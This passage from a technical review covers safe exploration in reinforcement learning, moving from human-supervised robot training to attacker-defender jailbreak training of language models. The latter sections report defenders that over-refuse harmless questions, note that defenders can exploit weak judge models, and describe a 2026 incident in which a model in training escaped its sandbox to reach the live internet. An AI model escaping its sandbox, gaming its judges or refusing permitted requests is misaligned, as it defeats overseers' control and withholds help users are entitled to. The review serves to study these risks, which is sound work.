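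An attacker's success rate also doesn't measure how often a policy will fail in ordinary use. An adversary that wins 42 percent of its games steers them into positions that may almost never come up otherwise. Uesato and colleagues can estimate an ordinary failure rate because they test only starting conditions that occur in ordinary use and know how likely each one is. Nobody knows how likely a future attacker is to behave in any particular way.

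Random tests that find no failures still put a limit on the failure rate under the tested conditions. Two versions of the humanoid never fell in 160,000 runs, and Uesato and colleagues assigned them a failure rate of 1 in 160,000 rather than zero. The true rate may be higher, since a rate of 1 in 53,000 would still produce no falls about 5 percent of the time. A directed search that finds nothing gives no comparable limit, because the result depends on how good the search was. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by how much computing it takes to train a successful adversary. Engineers can use this to compare defences, but a better method of attack can reduce the computing needed at any time.

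## Trials on physical robots

Testers can run a policy in simulation half a million times to look for a rare fall, but a physical robot seldom gets more than a few hundred test runs, and one fall can break it. Its cameras also pick up noise and changes in lighting that a simulator may leave out. Human supervisors add a delay. If a robot arm chooses ten actions a second, a supervisor who needs half a second to react is five actions late.

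### Learning to fly from demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, had machines such as autonomous helicopters in mind, which could easily crash if they explored too aggressively. Algorithms such as E³ could learn near-optimal policies, but they did so by deliberately steering the machine towards states they couldn't yet predict well. Abbeel and Ng instead assume that a teacher first demonstrates the task. The blog post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* outlines their algorithm:

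1. Record data while a person controls the machine.
2. Use all the data so far to build a model of how the machine responds.
3. Compute the policy with the highest return in that model.
4. Run this policy on the machine. If it works well, stop. Otherwise add the new data and go back to step 2.

The demonstrations cover the states the teacher visits, so the model predicts the teacher's own return fairly accurately. The best policy in the model must therefore have a predicted return at least as high as the teacher's. If that policy performs about as well in the test as the model predicted, it roughly matches or beats the teacher. If it does much worse, the machine must have reached states where the model was wrong, and the run supplies the missing data. The engineers therefore never have to send the machine anywhere just to gather data.

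The proof covers two kinds of problem. For problems with a finite number of states, Abbeel and Ng show that the algorithm scales polynomially with that number. For machines with linear dynamics, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the controls, plus noise, they show that it scales polynomially with the number of dimensions.

Accidents can still happen without explicit exploration. Suppose a teacher walks the robot along the middle row of the ledge in gusty wind, and the model treats the outer row the same way. It then predicts that a gust on the outer row only shifts the robot by one square, so the shorter route along the edge looks better. The first test may end in a fall. The fall corrects the model, and the next policy avoids the edge, but the robot is already wrecked. The proof limits how many tests can go wrong but not how much damage each one does, so it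 mainly provides assurance about the finished policy.

Apprenticeship learning later worked on real machines. Ge's lecture slides on *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* list four-legged locomotion and autonomous helicopters among the difficult control problems it helped to solve. These examples are evidence that the finished controllers worked, but they don't show how many crashes happened during development.

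### Correcting a robot arm by hand

Later systems let a person take control while the robot is still learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms to assemble computer parts and furniture, among other tasks. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

1. An operator steers the arm through successes and failures, and a classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images. During training, the learner receives a reward when the classifier detects a completed task.
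2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a *demonstration buffer*, a store of past steps.
3. The arm practises. If it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse.
4. The program stores the operator's steps in both the demonstration buffer and a second buffer for practice. The policy's own steps go only into the second one.
5. Each training update draws equally on the two buffers.

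The equal split gives the operator a lot of influence. Even if the operator has controlled only 5 percent of the practice steps, human-controlled steps make up 52.5 percent of the data in each update.

The learner estimates the return of each action from the rewards and shifts its policy towards actions with high estimates, so it can go beyond copying the operator's steps and find a faster method. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.61 if it comes after 50 steps and 0.74 after 30.

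Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for nearly every task, and 6 hours for fitting a timing belt. Each finished policy then succeeded in all of its 100 test runs. Luo and colleagues compared several training methods on three of the tasks:

| Training | Inserting a memory card | Assembling a car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the operator | 29% | 41% | 46% |
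| Reinforcement learning without human data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the two assembly tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over. It used as many demonstrations and corrections as HIL-SERL, so the difference comes from how each method used them. Corrections were essential for the dashboard task, where 200 demonstrations alone weren't enough, but they made no difference to the flipping task.

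The operator took over less often as training went on, and the learning curves for several tasks show the takeover rate falling to zero. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because early in training these inflate the estimated returns and make learning unstable. The simulated driving learners had a related problem, because they were rewarded for their teacher's driving.

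Luo and colleagues cite the computer starting up after the robot had assembled it as evidence that training hadn't damaged the delicate parts. This is a useful check, but it doesn't show how many parts broke or how many collisions occurred during training.

### Penalising the step before a takeover

A correction can be a poor example to copy. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, a learner that copies the driver learns to brake late, when it would do better to avoid getting so close. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the timing of takeovers as the learning signal. The reward is −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and the learner needs no other reward.

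Suppose the robot on the ledge steps onto the outer row and a person moves it back. A learner that copies the correction learns to step back from the outer row, but not to stay off it. RLIF penalises the step onto the outer row. If the person reacts five steps late, the penalty falls on a later step, but the learner can still trace it back to the original mistake. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that made the takeover inevitable five steps before the penalised one has a value of −0.99⁵, or about −0.95.

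The method assumes that people recognise mistakes more easily than they correct them. Luo and colleagues derive the bound

V\* − V ≤ min(V\* − V_judge, V\* − V_act) + δε/(1 − γ)

where V\* is the best possible return, V is the learner's, and V_act is what the person would achieve at the controls. V_judge is the return of the policy against which the person judges the robot. The person tends to step in when the robot's action looks worse by more than δ, and ε measures how often the policies disagree. Suppose the best return is 100, the person would achieve 60, and the person's judgement matches a policy worth 90. With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the learner is at most 20 points below the best return. The corresponding bound for DAgger is 50, because it depends only on the person's own control.

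Simulations supported the assumption. In a walking task, the simulated teacher scored about 20 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. A learner trained with RLIF reached 103 when the teacher stepped in after bad actions, but only 19 when it stepped in at random. The learner reached 34 when the teacher judged actions by a poor estimate of their value. HG-DAgger reached 12 with the same weak teacher.

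On a real robot arm, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded in all 20 test runs. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95 percent success rate. But RLIF penalises the robot only when a person takes over. A robot that stands still in a safe place gets no penalty unless the person takes over to make it move, and a dangerous action that nobody notices also goes unpenalised.

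### Training a delivery robot in fifteen minutes

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, combine both uses of a takeover. For each step under human control, the learner moves its estimate for the person's action towards +1 and its estimate for the action it would have taken towards −1. It also learns to imitate the person. To spread the values to earlier steps, it applies the usual update without any reward:

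Q(s, a) ← γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

RLIF would penalise the step that led to a takeover, whereas these updates give it a high value. If the person took over in state s′, the best action there is worth about +1, so the step that led to s′ also gets a value close to +1. The robot learns to get out of trouble as the person did, but these updates alone give it little reason to avoid trouble.

A four-wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor 20 metres long from colour and depth images, while avoiding obstacles and people. It took 2,000 steps, which is about 7 minutes of supervision, and the whole session lasted less than 15 minutes. The comparison method copied about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations. Each test had 20 trials:

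| Corridor test | Copy of demonstrations | Learning from takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

In a second task, the delivery robot and a four-legged robot learned to follow a person from about 4 metres away. The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, including sharp turns that nobody had demonstrated in training. The copied policy failed every sharp turn because it couldn't recover once the person left the camera's view.

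These success rates describe the finished policies. Peng and colleagues do not report how many takeovers or collisions occurred while the real robots were training. In the corridor tests, they count getting stuck and hitting something as the same kind of failure, so the 85 percent success rate with fixed obstacles could include anywhere from zero to three collisions.

### Letting a program decide when to help

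Watching a robot for hours is tedious, and a tired person reacts late. In October 2026, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, handed most of the job to a program, the *scheduler*, which learns when to help. It chooses between three ways of controlling a robot arm:

- the learner's current policy
- a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration
- *CodePolicy*, which combines simple movements and grips according to the estimated positions of objects

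The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus a penalty for each call for assistance and for long use of any controller. Suppose CodePolicy completes a task 80 percent of the time and the penalty for a call is 0.1. Ignoring discounting and the time penalty, the scheduler gets more reward from using the learner's policy once that policy succeeds more than 70 percent of the time. The learner regularly runs without assistance to test whether it has reached this point. The unassisted period grows after several good attempts and shrinks if the arm strays too far or a safety failure occurs.

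The five tasks were moving a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. Training took 29 to 131 minutes per task. The table gives averages over the five tasks, with 60 test runs for each:

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL (guidance from one demonstration) | 73.7% | 14.3% |
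| UniIntervene (recovery policy trained beforehand) | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

People and programs together still controlled 56 percent of the training steps under UniIntervene++, about the same as the human share under HIL-SERL. The new method mostly replaced the person with programs. In the ring task, though, as the learner improved, its share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent.

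When Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy in two tasks, success fell to zero in both. Replacing the learned scheduler with one that chose at random with fixed probabilities lowered success from 88 to 75 percent in the ring task and from 85 to 80 percent in towel folding. Learning when to help therefore improved the results, but it mattered less than having a program that could already do much of the task.

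A person could still override everything, and did so mostly early in training, when the learner might enter unsafe states. The 0.8 percent figure measures how long the person was in control, not how many emergencies occurred. In the ring task, the person controlled 0.3 percent of about 82,000 steps, which is roughly 250 steps, or 24 seconds. That time could have been two long corrections or dozens of quick ones, and Lin and colleagues report no counts of collisions or damage that would show which.

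### A robot arm that attacks another's grip

An adversary can also be a physical machine. In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) used Baxter, a two-armed robot. One arm learned to pick up objects while an adversary tried to make it drop them. One version of the adversary chose among 15 ways of shaking the arm that held the object. Another chose among 36 ways of grabbing the object with the second arm and pulling.

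The adversary corrects a weakness in the robot's own measure of success. A force sensor in the gripper registers a loose grip as a success, even if the object is about to slip out. Pinto and colleagues train the grasping network to minimise

L_p − α L_a

where L_p is 0 if the arm picks up the object and 1 if it doesn't, and L_a is 0 if the adversary then dislodges the object and 1 if it fails. If α is 0.5, a failed grasp scores 1, a loose one 0 and a firm one −0.5. The network therefore learns to prefer firm grips.

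A robot trained with an adversary picked up 82 percent of unfamiliar objects, compared with 68 percent for one trained without an adversary. The method also produced a better policy than using two robots to collect grasping data in parallel, so the advantage didn't come simply from having an extra arm. These results are for deployment, but the robot loses its grip more often in training, which is acceptable because a dropped object seldom matters. The robot and the adversary each make only one move per contest, so the contest doesn't test whether a robot can recover from a long series of disturbances.

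Robust adversarial reinforcement learning moved the contest between the learner and its adversary into a simulator in 2017. Pushes on a simulated robot can represent errors in the physics, but not glare on a camera or a person stepping out of a doorway. Peng and colleagues trained directly on physical mobile robots, choosing tasks in which noisy images and human behaviour are hard to simulate.

A policy can also learn to cope with disturbances without an adversary. In the HIL-SERL trials, people moved the motherboard while the robot was inserting a memory card, and in other tasks they forced its grippers open. The policies adjusted or picked the part up again. These were individual demonstrations, and they did not measure how often the policies recovered.

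### Safeguards outside the learner

In tasks that involve contact, HIL-SERL uses an *impedance controller*, which moves the arm as though a spring were pulling it towards a target. The controller also limits how far the target can be from the arm. If the spring has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and the limit is one centimetre, the pull can't exceed about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram object. This protects the robot from the start of training, when its actions are random and the learner hasn't yet learned to avoid danger. The safety of a training session may therefore be due more to the controller than to the learning method.

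Most of the possible failures in these tasks were also repairable rather than catastrophic. After a failed insertion or a dropped ring, a person or a program could reset the scene and let the robot try again. A delivery robot that drives towards a person is a more serious hazard, but during training a supervisor could take over with a joystick.

The trials had so few test runs that even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 percent (for 100 runs) or 14 percent (for 20 runs), at 95 percent confidence. The delivery robot failed three of 20 obstacle tests, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 to 38 percent. Results also depend on the conditions. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test run in its developers' laboratory, but in only 84 percent of runs when Lin and colleagues used it for other tasks.

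Trials seldom measure harm directly. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a method for learning from human corrections, reports success, human intervention and efficiency on five robot-arm tasks. The share of steps under human control doesn't show whether a takeover prevented damage to the robot or only saved time. In their work on RLIF, Luo and colleagues suggest that training under supervision may be safer in practice, but they leave the safety of such exploration to future research.

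*Trial without Error* compared protected learners with an unprotected one. The same comparison on a physical robot would destroy the equipment. Researchers could instead record the contact forces and the robot's intended action at every takeover, then replay those moments in a simulator to estimate how many would have ended in damage.

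## Evidence from the training of language models

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and a run is a complete answer. The model picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities, so it explores by answering the same question several times. A program or another model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model can use tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, its actions also include calls to those tools.

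A wrong answer to a maths problem harms nobody, so exploration in text alone seldom needs safeguards. Researchers mostly use a teacher because, on hard problems, the model may never find a right answer to learn from.

### When every attempt fails

Most of the experiments below use *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization). The model answers a question several times, and each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and become more likely, while the others get −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain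 a correct answer.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on a standard set of maths problems. It failed more than half of them even with 32 attempts at each. Rewarding the model for more varied tokens made its output increasingly random without enabling it to solve more problems. Mixing in easier problems didn't help either, because training kept improving the answers to those instead of the hard ones.

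### Starting from part of a solution

POPE stands for privileged on-policy exploration. It lets the model start from the beginning of a human-written solution:

1. Collect problems that the untrained model fails in all of 128 attempts.
2. Cut each solution at several evenly spaced points. Keep the shortest beginning from which the model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, use a random piece shorter than a quarter of the solution.
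3. Train with GRPO on an equal mix of the original problems and versions that include the beginning, with an instruction to continue from it.

The model trains only on what it writes itself, not on the human's words. In the ledge example, the equivalent would be starting the robot a few squares from the charger in half its runs. The robot would then reach the charger often enough to learn the last part of the route, but it would still have to find its own way to those squares from the usual start.

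Qu and colleagues think that language models can apply what they learn from guided attempts to unguided ones because they go back over earlier steps as they reason, and so also practise steps they will need without guidance. To test this, they told the model not to restate anything from the supplied text. It then did better on the guided problems and worse on the unguided ones, as their explanation predicts.

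The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

| Training | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Copying full human solutions | 2.0 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
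| The same with POPE | 14.0 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

The first column covers problems the model trained on, so the competition scores are better evidence of general ability. POPE raised those scores by between 0.1 and 7 points. Its clearest benefit was that the model still learned from hard problems when they were mixed with easy ones. Training the model to copy the human solutions made it worse at both competitions, probably because people write solutions in a very different style from the model's own reasoning.

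### Correcting an attempt midway

A student that learns to continue from a supplied beginning doesn't necessarily learn to write that beginning. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, published in October, therefore also train the student on the teacher's words. Their student makes eight attempts at each problem, six of them alone. In the other two it writes 512 tokens, a stronger model takes over for up to 4,096 tokens (8,192 in maths), and the student finishes. Training minimises

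L = L_GRPO + β_ref L_ref + β_T L_KL

The first term is the usual one for correct answers, and the second keeps the student close to its original behaviour. The third applies only to the teacher's tokens and measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. The student can therefore learn from the teacher's passage even if all eight attempts fail.

This distance is the *KL divergence*, which can be measured in two directions. With T for the teacher's probabilities and S for the student's, forward KL is Σ T log(T/S) and reverse KL is Σ S log(S/T). Suppose the teacher gives two good tokens 49 percent each and a bad one 2 percent. A student that puts 98 percent on one of the good tokens and 1 percent on each of the others has a forward KL of 1.58 and a reverse KL of 0.63. A student that gives each token a third has a forward KL of 0.32 and a reverse KL of 0.68. Forward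 KL is therefore much lower for the student that spreads its probability evenly, even though this includes the bad token, while reverse KL is slightly lower for the student that concentrates on one good token. On the hard logic puzzles, reverse KL gave an average success rate of 35.6 percent and forward KL 24.5 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student that almost never succeeds gains most from learning one method reliably.

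The puzzle student had 1.7 billion parameters and the maths student 4 billion. The table gives success rates in percent, with reverse KL for PIVOT:

| Training | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu | Hard maths | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a teacher | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0 | 20.7 | 49.7 |
| Supplied beginnings, as in POPE | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 22.1 | 46.6 |
| Token supervision on the student's own text | 41.7 | 13.9 | 2.9 | 17.1 | 43.4 |
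| PIVOT | 72.9 | 25.4 | 8.4 | 23.1 | 52.1 |

The gains are large on the puzzles and small in maths. The row for POPE is also slightly unfair to that method, which uses the shortest human-written beginning that works, because Yang and colleagues instead supplied a long, fixed-length passage written by the teacher model. Still, when they trained a student directly on the supplied beginnings in Survo, its success rate rose from under 1 percent to 59 percent, so most of the benefit seems to come from the supervision.

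The teacher's corrections also helped more when the mistakes were the student's own. When Yang and colleagues replaced the student's first 512 tokens with the teacher's, the student did substantially worse on Minesweeper, even though the teacher's opening was presumably better. DAgger is based on the same idea, that a learner needs advice about the states it reaches itself.

The POPE and PIVOT experiments count correct answers to maths problems or puzzles and do not measure safety. Although PIVOT's correction resembles the takeovers that protect robot arms, it comes at a fixed point whether or not the student has made a mistake, and most attempts get no correction. If some of the student's actions were dangerous, PIVOT would stop very few of them.

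### Training against an attacker

With chatbots, the usual concern is safety in deployment, where a user may word a harmful request so that the finished model helps with it. Adversarial training has an *attacker* produce such prompts and a *defender* learn to answer them safely. In an early version, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) had people search for descriptions of injuries that a filter missed, then retrained the filter on them. In the same year, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, as Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. In newer systems, both sides keep learning. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the answer. The attacker is rewarded if the answer is harmful, and the defender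 if it is safe.

A defender could win this game by refusing everything. *Over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, is similar to the behaviour of the simulated ant that kept its cost at zero by hardly moving. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested LLM-LAT, an existing defence that removed nearly all harmful answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. But the share of questions the model answered on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 92.4 to 0.4 percent.

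In Self-RedTeam, a system by Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker is also given harmless requests to disguise as suspicious ones, and it is rewarded if the defender refuses them. Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this game, a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely. The defender can always get a reward of at least 0 by refusing. If some prompt led to a harmful answer with a negative reward, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the defender would do worse than if it had refused. The proof requires an exact equilibrium, which they admit is hard to reach, and a judge that is never wrong. It also doesn't rule out needless refusals, because those count as safe.

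Bullwinkel and colleagues' system, AdvGRPO, uses separate models for the attacker and the defender and updates them in turn. The defender gets a reward for helpful answers to harmless requests. They train the attacker alone first, because an untrained attacker is so easy to fend off that the defender learns little from it.

The table compares defenders built on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of disguised harmful prompts, and WildJailbreak also has a harmless set. All figures are percentages:

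| Defender | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, DAN | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.9 | 39.3 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 48.9 | 22.2 | 97.9 | 96.0 |
| AdvGame (an earlier system) | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 21.2 | 24.0 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

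All four defenders are clearly safer than the model they started from, but their ranking is much less certain. The Self-RedTeam row uses its developers' own figures, while Bullwinkel and colleagues list Self-RedTeam at 82.8 percent on XSTest, a number they took from the AdvGame paper. The two XSTest figures for nominally the same system differ by 13 points, which is more than many of the differences in the table.

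The last two rows show a common tradeoff of training against a stronger adversary. With the larger attacker, the defender gave fewer harmful answers but refused 11.2 percent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 0.8 percent before training. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe compliance as preserved, which is true of XSTest but overstates the WildJailbreak result.

### Attacks the defender has not met

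An adaptive attacker seems to help with transfer. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, both built on a 14-billion-parameter model. On WildJailbreak, the fixed-attack defender gave harmful answers to 50.5 percent of prompts, compared with 37.2 percent for Self-RedTeam. On DAN, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.4 and 10.6 percent.

They also used three attack methods that adapt their prompts to the defender under test. Training the 7-billion-parameter defender reduced the success rate of one method from 30.5 to 18.5 percent and of another from 55.5 to 33.6 percent. The third method, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 80 percent of the time, down from 88 percent, so training added little protection against it.

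In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built their experiment around unseen attacks, so their attacker starts without examples of known attacks and has to find its own. Its reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for getting past the defender and one for preserving the original request. A rewrite that scores 0.9 and 0.1 earns 0.09, whereas an average would give it 0.5, so the attacker gets little reward for turning a harmful request into a harmless one.

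The defender, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained on about 800 of the successful attacks and 800 plain harmful requests. GRPO had the same difficulty here as on hard maths problems. The defender complied nearly every time at first, so there were few refusals to reinforce. By the end of this training, the defender refused 48 percent of the attacks. The researchers then collected the best refusals, had another model write refusals for the prompts that had none, and trained the defender to imitate them, with an equal number of harmless examples mixed in.

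The researchers tested the trained model with five attack methods on two sets of requests, scoring responses from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful answer. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a drop of 43.2 percent. Scores fell in nine of the ten combinations of attack method and request set, though only by 20 to 28 percent for a method that revises its prompt after each refusal. In the tenth, which translated requests into less common languages, the score rose from 0.04 to 0.115. When the researchers repeated the training with attacks from just one known method, the average drop was 28.6 percent, so the variety of attacks accounts for part of the improvement.

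The training had serious drawbacks. CHASE's defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44.4 percent of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest. It answered most requests for definitions but only 8 percent of those set in a game or a story. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals by arguing that attackers rely heavily on fictional settings. The refusals may be acceptable for a bank's help desk, but they would make the model nearly useless to a novelist.

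How well a defence transfers depends on how varied the attacks remain during training, and experiments disagree on whether training the defender alongside the attacker keeps them varied. In Self-RedTeam, an attacker facing a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86 percent of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30 percent when both sides learned. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker's range of attacks narrowed even though the defender was also learning, and two published remedies didn't fix this. They suspect this narrowing is why their defender remained weak on DAN.

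These tests are also weaker than the ones that beat the defended Go programs, where researchers trained a new attacker against each finished defence. The adaptive methods above revise their prompts but do not train a new attacker. Most of the scores come from judge models, and a defender can benefit from whatever its judge fails to detect, as the Road Runner learner did with its blocker. Liu and colleagues checked for this with independent judges and still found improvements.

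### Training with live tools

All these experiments kept the model's answers inside the training program, but a tool call can affect another computer. In The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, Casey Chu of OpenAI describes how ChatGPT agent was trained: "We essentially give the model all these tools, lock it in a room". The agent then experiments, and training rewards it for the result. The safety of this kind of exploration depends on the room, which in practice is a *sandbox*, a computing environment with restricted access to everything outside it.

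In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet without permission. OpenAI ended that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). It resumed reinforcement learning on October 1, after 11 days of repairs and tests, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had not verified OpenAI's fixes to weaknesses they had found in an earlier review.

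This was a failure of training-time safety, even though OpenAI said that its reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. As in the ledge example, the penalty came only after the action, which had already reached a system outside the company. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its sandboxes and repaired the flaws they found. This adversarial testing was applied to the sandboxes rather than to the model being trained.

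The experiments with attackers and defenders have comparison groups and published scores, but they test small models that produce only text. OpenAI's account covers a frontier model with real tools, but the company chose what to disclose about its own systems and did not report how many runs had no problems. Neither kind of evidence shows how often exploration with live tools causes harm, or whether a teacher or adversarial training would have prevented the September incident.
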